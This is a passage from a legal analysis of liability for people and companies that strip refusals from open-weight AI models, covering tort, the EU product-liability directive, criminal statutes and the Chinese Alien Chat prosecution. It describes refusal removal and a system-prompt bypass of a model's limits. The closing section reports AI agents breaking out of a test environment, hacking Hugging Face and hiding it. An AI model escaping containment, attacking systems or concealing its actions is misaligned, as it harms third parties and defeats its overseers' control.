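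Abliteration.ai runs a business. It could argue that it sells a service rather than a product, because customers never receive the model, but Character A.I. also ran on its owner's systems, and that did not defeat Garcia's claim.

### What counts as a defect when the label says "uncensored"

One common test is whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the claimants in *Raine v. OpenAI* use this test against ChatGPT. The test works badly against a model advertised as uncensored, because the person who downloads it gets what they expected. An injured stranger may have expected something safer, but the test is usually based on the buyer's expectations.

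The other common test weighs a product's risks against its benefits, and often requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. The original model seems an obvious choice, since it has much the same abilities and still refuses. The modifier would answer that the modified model is meant not to refuse, so a model that refuses is a different product. Courts have usually accepted similar arguments from gun makers, whose products are dangerous when they work as intended. Maryland's highest court made an exception in 1985 for cheap handguns that it thought had little lawful use, but the state legislature reversed that decision three years later.

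A narrower alternative would be more persuasive, such as a version that answers questions about medicine, sex and ordinary computer security but still refuses to help with mass-casualty weapons. Most lawful users would lose little. The claimant would need an expert to show that a modifier could have made such a version and that its remaining refusals would have stopped this particular user.

A failure-to-warn claim would rarely help, because the user already knows that the model does not refuse requests, and someone planning an attack would ignore a warning against it.

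### When alteration protects the original developer

The original developer can usually argue that its model refused harmful requests when released and that somebody else removed this behavior. The fourth requirement of section 402A addresses this situation, and the best-known cases involve factories whose owners removed safety guards from machines.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, despite evidence that it knew how this customer altered its machines. The same court was less protective of manufacturers in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), where it let the claimant argue that a forklift was defective because its overhead guard was detachable and it was designed to run without it. In *Liriano v. Hobart*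 (1998), which concerned a meat grinder without its guard, the court added that a manufacturer may have to warn about the danger of an alteration even when it is not liable for the design.

An open-weight model resembles the moulding machine in that developers supply no switch for turning refusals off, so the modifier has to alter the model itself. It resembles the forklift in that developers publish the weights so that people can change them, and Meta advertises the freedom to tailor safety. A licence that forbids removing refusals strengthens the comparison with the moulding machine, while Apache 2.0, which permits it, strengthens the comparison with the forklift.

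Many other states put more weight on foreseeability than New York did in *Robinson*. In those states, a manufacturer that could reasonably have expected the alteration loses the automatic protection and has to defend its original design. Foreseeability would be easy to prove here. Google has called abliteration a known challenge for all open models. The law firm Akerman notes that the underlying research has been public since 2024, and reports that Weidmann said he removed the guardrails from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

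The claimant would still have to prove that the original model was defective. This requires showing that the developer could have made its refusals harder to remove, at a reasonable cost and without making the model much less useful to everyone else.

If a company builds a paid service on Llama, the claimant could also argue that Llama is a defective component. In *Garcia*, the judge considered whether Google had supplied a component of Character A.I. She said it would not be enough that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had made public, but she let the claim continue because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and computing power to this particular app. An open-weight developer supplies the component itself, which exposes it to more liability risk than publishing an idea would, but it normally has no involvement in what a modifier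 does next.

### The EU's new directive

The European Union has rewritten its product liability rules to address software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Models released before then stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

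A modified model can come under the new rules even if the original does not, because the directive treats a product as new once somebody substantially modifies it and puts it back on the market. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024. If a company removes the model's refusals and starts selling the result in January 2027, the new rules cover the company's version, while the old ones still cover Meta's.

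A directive does not bind private companies or individuals by itself. Member states have to write it into national law, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there cannot rely on the directive against a modifier. The national court would interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the injured person might be able to seek compensation from the state.

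The directive treats software as a product whether people download it or use it on someone else's servers, and its preamble gives AI systems as an example. This settles most of the dispute in American law over whether software is a product. The directive does not count information as a product, and the preamble's examples of information include e-books and "the mere source code of software". A modifier might argue that a file of weights is also mere information, but a model that runs and answers questions looks much more like an AI system than an e-book. A toolmaker who publishes source code, as Weidmann did, has a better argument that the exclusion applies.

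**Modifiers as manufacturers.** A person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as a manufacturer. Where product-safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee the change.
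- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that companies that substantially modify general-purpose models become manufacturers in this way. Removing refusals changes how a model performs and seems to increase the risk. But if Google's risk assessment for a Gemma model discussed abliteration, a modifier could argue that Google foresaw the change, so the modification was not substantial. If a court accepted that argument, Google's care would count against it. A court could avoid this result by reading "foreseen" to cover only changes that a manufacturer planned for and assessed as part of the product, not every abuse it predicted.

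The licence could also affect a developer's liability. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and the manufacturer then cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose later. Meta forbids refusal removal, so it does not consent. Apache 2.0 lets anyone modify the work, and a claimant could argue that a developer who used it authorised the removal in advance. The developer would answer that a general permission to edit is not consent to every edit. If the claimant won, developers with the most permissive licences would carry the greatest liability for other people's changes.

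The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and posting such software on an open repository does not normally count as supplying it commercially. This protects most hobbyists. Even if a model's licence is too restrictive to qualify as open source, as Meta's probably is, a person is liable as a manufacturer only for products supplied commercially.

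Meta would find it harder to rely on the exclusion, because supply can be commercial even when free. The preamble also treats software as commercial if it is supplied in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. Meta collects a name and date of birth from people who download Llama through its official page, so a claimant would want to know how Meta uses this data.

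If a company builds a paid product on free software that a hobbyist posted, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for defects in that software.

**Damage.** Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that they do not use for professional purposes. They cannot claim for purely financial loss or a breach of privacy alone. Someone who loses their savings to a scam that a modified model helped to write therefore has no claim under the directive, but may have one under national law. A licence term disclaiming liability has no effect against an injured person. American negligence law also restricts claims for purely financial loss.

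A product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large can expect. This test suits an injured stranger better than an American test based on the buyer's expectations. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so labelling a model "uncensored" would not be a complete defence. The court must consider reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse. But the preamble's examples of misuse involve a distracted machine operator and a child, and elsewhere it refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A defendant would argue that this does not include planning a bombing.

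**Proof.** The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but excessively difficult to prove. The preamble gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such difficulty. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions. Disclosure covers only evidence that the defendant has, so it would produce little from a service that keeps no record of its customers' requests.

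### Duty and breach in negligence

In the United States, negligence is a more natural claim against a hobbyist than product liability because it doesn't depend on whether the model is a product or the hobbyist is a commercial seller. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury.

In Florida, a person who creates a foreseeable risk to others owes them a duty of care if that person can control the risk. Judge Conway found that Character Technologies could owe such a duty because it had released the app and could control the danger. Someone who modifies a model and uploads it loses that control at the upload, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards, while a company that runs the modified model for its customers keeps control for as long as it runs it.

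Other states often start from the rule that people have no duty to protect strangers from a third person's crimes unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the criminal. OpenAI has made a similar argument in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to alert anyone. A modifier who never sees any requests could make this argument even more convincingly. The claimant would answer that the modifier made and distributed the dangerous version, which goes beyond failing to protect someone.

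A related claim, negligent entrustment, covers a person who gives something dangerous to someone they have reason to think will misuse it, such as a car to a drunk driver. A woman has brought this claim, among others, against OpenAI in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). The claim would fail against an anonymous uploader, who does not know who downloads the model. It could succeed against a paid service that read a customer's alarming requests and kept answering.

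To decide whether someone took reasonable care, American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Judges and juries rarely have real numbers to put into the formula, but it identifies what the parties will argue about. For a modifier, the precaution might be keeping refusals about weapons or not publishing the model at all. Neither costs the modifier much, though the burden also includes what lawful users would lose.

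Following common practice is not a complete defence to negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not carrying a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one at the time, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without one. The paper argues that voluntary AI safety standards can gain legal force in the same way, because a court may use them to decide what was reasonable.

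### When the end user's crime breaks the chain

A deliberate crime by someone else often relieves an earlier careless person of liability, in which case lawyers call the crime a superseding cause. This rule has an exception, which matters most for modified models. The defendant can still be liable if the risk of such a crime is what made their conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves a broken lock on the street door after a series of burglaries can still be liable for the next one.

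A claimant would argue that developers train models to refuse mainly to prevent criminal misuse, so criminal misuse is also the main danger of removing the refusals. This argument is strongest against someone who offered a model for illegal hacking and weakest against someone who removed refusals that interfered with writing fiction.

Even when crime is foreseeable, some courts will not impose liability on a distant supplier. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with illegally obtained handguns sued the manufacturers for careless marketing. New York's highest court found no duty, partly because so many people and transactions stood between a manufacturer and a shooting. A modifier whose model has passed through several accounts could make the same argument. The argument would probably be weaker for a paid service, since there are fewer steps between the service and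 its customer.

Courts are now considering cases of violence by people who used ordinary chatbots. The closest to a case brought by an injured stranger concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), a state lawsuit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a federal one concerns whether it contributed to his suicide. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case. Courthouse News reports that he ruled only on whether to wait for the state court. OpenAI has also filed dozens of motions to dismiss lawsuits by victims of the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and their families (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

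Because OpenAI ran the chatbot, these claimants can ask the company for the conversations and find out what it knew. Someone hurt through an open-weight model would lack this advantage if the modifier had only published a file, because the modifier would have no conversations to hand over.

The maker of a tool for removing safety training is less directly connected to the injury than the person who modifies the model. A claimant might allege that the toolmaker aided the wrong. Under the law Judge Conway applied, this requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help. She thought Google might have given such help because it tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies. She contrasted this with Twitter, which the Supreme Court refused in 2023 to hold liable for a terrorist group's use of a platform open to everybody. A free program for removing safety training is also open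 to everybody, and its maker will seldom know about any particular attack.

### Proving that the model made a difference

The claimant must also show that the injury would probably not have happened without the defendant's wrong. For a modified model, this means showing that the attacker used it, received an answer that the original would have refused to give, relied on that answer, and was unable or unlikely to get the same help elsewhere.

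A court could test part of this directly. Hacker and Holweg recommend that developers keep the base model, so that an expert can run the same request on both the base and modified models and see which one produces the harmful output. If only the modified model complies, removing the safety training changed the answer. The result may be less clear if the base model sometimes complies too, as the unmodified models in Sokhansanj's tests did, or if it complies when the user rewords the request.

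The claimant has a harder problem if the same information was available elsewhere. If the model repeated facts from a chemistry textbook, the defendant will say that the attacker could have read the book. The claimant can answer that finding, combining and correcting scattered information takes skill, and that the attacker didn't need that skill because of the model. Months of failed attempts before the attacker used the model would be good evidence of this.

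The defendant can also argue that, without this model, the attacker could have downloaded one of thousands of other modified models in minutes. A court that applied the usual test of causation strictly might accept this and dismiss the claim. But every modifier could then escape liability by pointing to the others, and a judge might well refuse to let one wrongdoer rely on the likelihood that another would have done the same. This defence is stronger for someone who published the five-hundredth modified version of Llama than for someone who published the first uncensored version of a much more capable model.

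Causation is easier to prove when the attacker used something the model made than when the model only gave general advice, which leaves no such trace in the crime. If the model wrote the malware that shut down a hospital's computers, investigators may be able to match the code to a file on the attacker's machine.

### An injured stranger

Suppose that in 2027 a man sets off a home-made bomb outside a shop and injures Ruth, a passer-by. On his laptop, police find conversations in which a modified version of Llama 3.3 helped him plan the attack. Meta's original model refuses the same requests. In the first scenario, he downloaded the modified model free from an anonymous account. In the second, he paid a company that had removed the refusals itself and ran the model for its customers. Both modified models first appeared in January 2027. The table compares Ruth's position in Florida and France,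 assuming that France has put the directive into national law.

| Defendant | Florida | France |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous uploader | No strict liability, because the uploader is not a commercial seller, but possibly negligence | No liability under the directive, because the supply was not commercial, but possibly fault under ordinary French law |
| Paid service | Strict liability is uncertain, and negligence is the better claim | Liable as manufacturer if Ruth proves a defect |
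| Meta | Can rely on the alteration, and may face a negligence claim over the release | The 1985 rules apply, and Meta can say that the defect arose after release |

If the model came from the anonymous account, Ruth has no strict liability claim against the uploader in either place. The EU directive does not cover the upload because it was free and non-commercial. Ruth would have to identify the uploader and then prove negligence. If Hugging Face hosted the file, it would argue that it only stored what someone else had posted.

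The paid service is a much better defendant. In Florida, Ruth could argue that the company knew why developers train models to refuse, removed the refusals for profit, and could have checked its customers or blocked requests about explosives. The man's crime would not necessarily break the chain of causation, because refusals are meant to hinder that kind of crime. Her strict liability claim is weaker, since the company sold exactly what it advertised and may persuade the court that the harm came from information rather than a product.

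In France, the company could not avoid liability by calling itself a service. It could not rely on the man's crime either, because under the directive a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability where a defect also caused the damage. Ruth could ask for the company's records and might benefit from a presumption that the defect contributed to her injury. The company would mainly deny that there was a defect, arguing that the public does not expect a general tool, such as a drill, to prevent its owner's crimes. Ruth could answer that the model, unlike a drill, can explain how to build a bomb, and that the directive's preamble recognises a legitimate expectation that designers will prevent hazardous behaviour in software.

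If the company had instead built its service on the anonymous upload, its position in France would be the same, because it would still be the manufacturer of what it sold. In Florida, it could argue that someone else had removed the refusals, but it would have knowingly chosen that version.

### Whether releasing a model with removable refusals is itself unreasonable

Ruth's negligence claim against Meta would be that it acted carelessly when it released a powerful model whose refusals a stranger could remove in ten minutes. The claim would not depend on any defect in the modified version. Some proposed statutes would make developers liable without fault, but under ordinary negligence law she would have to persuade a court that a reasonable company would have acted differently.

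The case for holding a developer liable starts from its knowledge that people will remove the refusals. After release, it can neither stop them nor help the victims. It is also the last party with a chance to test the model properly. It could delay the release, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or offer the most capable version only through its own servers. Kierans and colleagues compare AI developers with the operators of nuclear plants, who remain liable for harm by outsiders if their security was inadequate. They conclude that AI companies should likewise remain responsible for harm when others misuse their systems.

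The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a plant operator keeps its fuel and is responsible for securing it, whereas an open-weight developer deliberately gives the model away, for reasons that many people think good. Researchers can study it, hospitals can run it without sending patients' records to another company, and small firms can adapt it cheaply. Under Hand's formula, losing these benefits is part of the burden of not releasing the model. Developers can also argue that no safeguard yet reliably survives determined editing, so a duty to use one would amount to a ban on open weights.

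They can also point out that companies often publish a base version of a model, which has not had safety training and so has no refusals to remove, alongside the version for ordinary users. If publishing the base version is reasonable, it is hard to see why adding removable refusals would make the release careless. A claimant could reply that publishing the base version may also have been careless, depending on what the model can do.

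Hacker and Holweg would generally not hold the original developer liable for risks that arise solely from how others apply the model, unless the developer failed to warn adequately about known limitations. Their position seems right for most of the models people have modified so far, because a determined attacker could have found the same help elsewhere. It is much less convincing for a model that can guide an amateur through a serious attack.

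The most damaging evidence would be the developer's own tests. If a company removed a model's refusals in testing before release, found that the model gave substantial help with a biological weapon and published the model anyway, a jury could easily find the company careless. According to Akerman, Meta pointed the Financial Times to a framework under which it does not publicly release models that pose a "catastrophic" risk without mitigation. Ruth's lawyers would ask whether Meta had counted refusals as part of that mitigation when it knew how easily people could remove them.

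## Criminal statutes on misuse

The man who bombed the shop in Ruth's case committed serious crimes, and a prosecutor would not have to show where he learned to make the bomb. People who contributed earlier, such as the person who removed the model's refusals or the company that sold the bomber access, are much harder to prosecute. Neither US federal law nor UK law makes refusal removal itself a crime. A prosecutor therefore has to use a statute against making a tool for abuse, helping with another person's crime, or producing illegal material.

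A criminal court can punish a hobbyist who cannot pay damages. But the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and for most of these offences that includes what the defendant knew or intended.

### Making or possessing a harmful model

A new offence in England and Wales comes closest to banning a type of AI model. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating images of child sexual abuse or making their creation easier. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover a file of weights as well as a website that runs a model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and the prosecution does not have to show that anyone produced an image.

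The state of mind that the prosecution must prove depends on the charge. For making or adapting, the phrase "for use for creating" implies a purpose, though a court will have to decide how much proof of that purpose to require. For possession and supply, the Act gives defendants a defence if they prove that they did not know what the thing was and had no cause to suspect it. People who run the large Hugging Face accounts that convert and repost other people's models would have trouble with this defence if they reposted a model without reading a description that mentioned children.

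A site that stores a user's upload commits no offence if it did not know what the file was when it arrived and removes it promptly on finding out. People who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime also have a defence, which a safety researcher might be able to use. If a company commits the offence, a director who consented to it or connived at it is guilty too.

The offence, in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, may not be in force yet. The section needs a separate order to start it, and in August the official online text of the Act still marked it as prospective. Kingsley Napley (2026), a London law firm, wrote that the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 and would take effect on 29 June, but the June date is wrong for section 72. Older British law already covers the images themselves, including realistic computer-generated ones.

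A general-purpose text model without refusals falls outside the offence for two reasons. First, the Act covers only images, meaning photographs, realistic imitations of photographs, and certain drawings and cartoons. The modified Gemma model that wrote stories about child abuse for the Financial Times produced no images. Second, someone who removes all of a model's refusals makes it more likely to answer requests of every kind, but does not adapt it specifically for making such images. If it were enough that a tool could make such images, the offence would cover ordinary photo-editing software.

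A prosecutor might argue that a text model can help someone make abuse images by writing prompts for an image generator. That argument could work against someone who had retrained a model to write such prompts, but it is unlikely to work against someone who had only run Heretic on a chat model. A person who trains an image generator on abuse images clearly commits the offence. If they only remove the filter that blocks nudity, the result would depend on other evidence of their purpose, such as the name they gave the model or the forum where they posted it.

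Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence of making or supplying tools that generate fake intimate images, and the EU's AI rules ban similar tools. In the United States, a 2025 Tennessee law targets technology specifically designed to create AI-generated child abuse material. All of these laws depend on what a tool is for, as does the British offence of supplying articles for hacking. An uncensored chat model has too many uses to fit easily within any of them.

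### Helping another person's crime

US law has several offences for people who help criminals. The table sets out the four that seem most relevant to a modified model.

| US statute | Conduct | What the defendant must know or intend | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 842(p), weapons information | Teaching how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or distributing information about it | Intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient plans to use it for one | 20 years |
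| 18 U.S.C. 2339A, support for terrorist crimes | Providing property, services, training or expert advice | Knows or intends that the support will be used for a listed crime, such as a bombing | 15 years, or life if someone dies |
| 18 U.S.C. 2339B, support for terrorist groups | Providing the same kinds of support to a designated foreign terrorist organisation | Knows that the organisation is designated or engages in terrorism | 20 years, or life if someone dies |
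| 18 U.S.C. 2, aiding and abetting | Helping someone commit any federal crime | Intends to help that crime succeed | The same as for the crime itself |

Refusal removal alone is not enough for any of the four.

**Weapons information.** Congress passed section 842(p) in 1999, mainly out of concern about bomb recipes on the internet. The statute has no exception for publicly available information. In 2020 a US Army soldier pleaded guilty under it after giving bomb-making instructions online to several people, including an undercover FBI agent, and received a 30-month sentence.

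The statute covers information pertaining to weapons "in whole or in part", and a model that can explain how to build a bomb must contain some such information. A modifier could still argue that the model is not "information pertaining to" explosives because most of what it contains has nothing to do with them. The prosecution would have more difficulty proving the required mental state. An uploader who wants people to have an unrestricted model does not necessarily intend anyone to commit a crime of violence. The prosecution could instead prove that the uploader knew what a particular recipient planned, but someone who posts a file for strangers usually knows nothing about the people who download it.

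The definition of material support in sections 2339A and 2339B includes intangible property, which could cover model weights, and services, which could cover running a model for a customer. It also includes expert advice based on technical knowledge.

Under section 2339A, the prosecution must connect the support to a terrorist crime that the defendant knew about or intended. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a person can be guilty under section 2339B without wanting to further any attack, as long as they knew what kind of organisation they were helping. But they must also knowingly provide the support to the organisation. If a member of ISIS downloads a publicly posted model, the uploader has not knowingly provided anything to ISIS. The man in the pro-ISIS chat room that NPR found may only have been a sympathiser, so if someone had customised a model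 at his request, the prosecution would still have to prove a link to the group.

Federal aiding-and-abetting law treats a person who helps with a crime as if they had committed it. It covers every federal crime, including fraud and hacking, so it applies far more widely than the terrorism statutes. Someone must have committed the crime, and the helper must have taken some step to assist, intending it to succeed. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court added that the helper must know about the crime early enough to walk away. A modifier who learns of a fraud only after it has happened does not meet that requirement.

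### Why general awareness of misuse is not enough

Most people who remove a model's safety training must realise that someone will use it to do harm. The Supreme Court has twice considered whether such general awareness makes a supplier an accomplice, and both times unanimously decided that it did not. Both cases were civil, but the Court based its reasoning on the criminal law of aiding and abetting.

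*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) followed an attack on an Istanbul nightclub in which an ISIS gunman killed 39 people. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They said the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little about it. The Supreme Court assumed the companies knew, but ruled for them because they had treated ISIS like any other user and nothing tied their services to this particular attack. The relatives needed to show "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrongdoing.

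A prosecutor could try to distinguish a modifier from platforms such as Twitter by arguing that the modifier deliberately makes a product more dangerous, while Twitter was accused mostly of failing to remove people.

*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) makes that distinction less useful, because gun makers deliberately make dangerous products too. Mexico sued several American manufacturers over guns smuggled to drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most such lawsuits, so Mexico had to show that they had aided and abetted illegal sales. It said the companies knew that some dealers sold to traffickers, kept supplying the trade anyway, and designed guns that appealed to cartels, including military-looking rifles and guns with Spanish names. Justice Kagan's opinion held that this amounted at most to indifference. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers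 had helped with, and many law-abiding people also like such guns.

Someone who modifies a model is in a closely comparable position. They supply a legal product with lawful users, know that some others will abuse it, and do not choose who gets it. The same is true of a toolmaker, who is a step further from the crime. Under these two decisions, neither is an accomplice merely because misuse was predictable.

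### What would change the answer

In *Taamneh*, the Court left open that a business might be liable if it sold a terrorist group "such dangerous wares" that the sale would amount to helping with a foreseeable attack. The justices pointed to *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. The company encouraged his bulk orders with discounts and kept selling after officials warned it about such customers. The Court held that a jury could find that the company had joined the doctor's illegal scheme.

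Marek, who posted an uncensored version of Llama, would face a very different case if he helped a stranger who had told him about a planned crime. Suppose the stranger writes that he wants to rob pensioners by phone and asks which settings make the model most convincing. If Marek answers and the stranger goes on to commit the fraud, Marek could be guilty of aiding wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. If the stranger instead says he wants to blow up a federal building and Marek tells him how to get bomb instructions from the model, section 842(p) might apply even if no attack follows.

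Marketing aimed at criminals can also establish the missing intent. Mexico lost its suit against gun makers partly because their advertising also appealed to lawful buyers. An advertisement for a model that "writes phishing pages your bank won't catch", posted on a forum for stolen credit cards, has no comparable lawful audience.

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer from Arkansas, was prosecuted over NanoCore, a program he wrote for controlling computers remotely. Such software has legitimate uses, and Huddleston at first said he had meant NanoCore for those. But he had sold it on a forum popular with hackers, and in 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, admitting that he had intended some buyers to use it maliciously. A court sentenced him to 33 months in prison. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether the forum sales alone proved his intent. A free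 tool on GitHub with a general description would give a prosecutor much less evidence of intent.

A company that runs a modified model has more chances to learn about a crime than someone who publishes a file. If police told it that a customer was planning an attack and it kept serving him, it could hardly deny knowing. A service that keeps no records may never learn of a crime, which raises the question of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court treated people as having knowledge if they believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Prosecutors could point to a policy of deleting every request. The company would answer that many businesses promise not to keep customers' data, and that a general suspicion about customers is not a belief about any one of them.

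In English law, the Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to do something capable of helping with one or more crimes while believing that at least one of them will be committed and that the act will help. The person need not know which crime it will be, and the offence applies even if no one commits it. On its face, this could cover someone who uploads a modified model and is sure that some downloader will use it to commit fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that the uploader believed a crime would be committed, not just that one might be. The Act also gives a defence to people who acted reasonably, which a modifier with many lawful users would rely on.

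### Producing harmful output

Several newer laws cover what people make with AI, regardless of the model used. The main federal one is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture or video of an identifiable person online without their consent, including realistic fakes ("digital forgeries" in the statute).

For a fake of an adult, the prosecution must also show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it, including psychological harm. Pictures on a matter of public concern are exempt. If the fake shows a child, the publisher must have meant to humiliate or harass the child or to gratify someone's sexual desire. The maximum sentence is two years for a fake of an adult and three for a fake of a child. Threatening to publish a fake is a separate offence.

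The Act does not punish someone who makes an image and shows it to nobody. AI Forensics recorded requests that were mostly for sexual images, and many of the people who made them would therefore break this law only if they posted the results. State laws vary on whether making an image without sharing it is a crime, and on what mental state the crime requires.

| Law | Conduct | Mental state | Maximum for the basic offence |
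|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Publishing online | Knowing, with intent to harm or actual harm | 2 years |
| Virginia (2019) | Sharing or selling | Malicious, with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate | 12 months |
| Texas (2023, later widened) | Producing or distributing | Knowing | 1 year |
| California (2024) | Creating and distributing | Intentional, where the person knows or should know that it will cause serious distress | 6 months |

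These laws cover only pictures and video, so they hardly apply to language models. Removing a model's refusals breaks none of them, because the modifier has not made or published a picture of anyone. The modifier could be guilty of aiding and abetting, but only with the kind of intent the Supreme Court required in *Smith & Wesson*.

Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required many platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The requirement, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, covers the image but not the software that produced it, so a victim cannot use it to get a model removed from Hugging Face. San Francisco has instead filed a civil lawsuit against the makers of "undressing" websites.

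Federal laws on child abuse images are much harsher. A person who produces or distributes an obscene image of a child faces 5 to 20 years in prison, even if the image does not show a real child. Prosecutors used this law in *United States v. Anderegg*, a 2024 Wisconsin case against a man accused of making thousands of such images with Stable Diffusion. Anyone can download the weights of this image generator, but prosecutors did not charge whoever supplied the model. In 2025 the trial judge dismissed the count for private possession on constitutional grounds and let the others proceed.

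Text can also be criminal, though this is less common. In *United States v. Arthur* (2022), the Fifth Circuit upheld convictions under federal obscenity law, which has never been limited to pictures, of a Texas man who had run a website of stories about the sexual abuse of children. Someone who published the stories that the Financial Times got from its modified model could face a similar charge. A court would consider, among other things, whether the text had serious literary value. The person who removed the model's refusals would face little risk of prosecution unless they had built the model for such stories and promoted it that way. A service that generated the stories itself and sold them to customers would have a more direct role.

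### The Alien Chat case

Chinese prosecutors have charged people who ran a service of this kind, a companion app called Alien Chat that offered users conversation and emotional support from an AI character. Two developers launched it in 2023, and police detained them in April 2024. By then it had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, according to court documents described in The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026).

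The developers used a model made by another company outside China. HaystackID's *When AI Becomes Accomplice*, a newsletter from a US legal services firm, quotes the court's finding that they "wrote and modified system prompts to bypass the ethical constraints" of that model. A system prompt is the standing instructions a service gives a model before the user types anything. The developers used these instructions to get around the model's refusals, whereas a modifier removes refusals from the weights. Their method was closer to jailbreaking, except that they did it once, for all customers.

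In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted two developers of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The court relied on a sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of the chats, or 29%, as obscene. The developers were charged under Article 363 of China's Criminal Law, which allows up to three years in prison in ordinary cases, up to ten in serious ones and up to life in the most serious.

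The convictions are not final. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjourned the appeal in January 2026 to wait for expert opinions on technical questions (Zhang, 2026, *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*). The appeal was still pending in mid-April (Cao, 2026, *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI*).

The bypass seems to have served mainly as evidence of intent. Article 363 punishes making obscene material for profit and contains nothing about safety limits, but the rewritten prompts helped to rebut the defence that users had steered a harmless chatbot into sexual conversations. An American prosecutor could use refusal removal the same way. If a company removed a model's refusals and then sold illegal material the model generated, it would be harder for the company to call the output an accident.

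The case is a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere. China bans pornography in general, and many of the chats would have been legal between adults in the United States or Britain. The developers also ran the service, took the money and kept the conversations, which police could then read. None of that applies to someone who only uploads a file. But China has also convicted some people who were less directly involved. The OECD's *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, mentions convictions of people who sold tools and tutorials for making pornography with AI. Those defendants look more like toolmakers, though they sold their products for a purpose that is illegal in China.

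### The Senate push for criminal liability

In the United States, the demand for new criminal penalties arose because AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, hacked other people's computers without anyone telling them to. In one incident, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, attacked Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in reports on the incident, they would read like a criminal indictment with a confession attached. But the CFAA, the federal hacking law, applies only if a person knew that the access was unauthorised, and no one at OpenAI had ordered the attack. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*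 (Johnson, 2026) that he would not consider a charge under the current CFAA. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon, disagreed, arguing that a company can plead ignorance the first time, but after several such incidents it knows what its agents may do.

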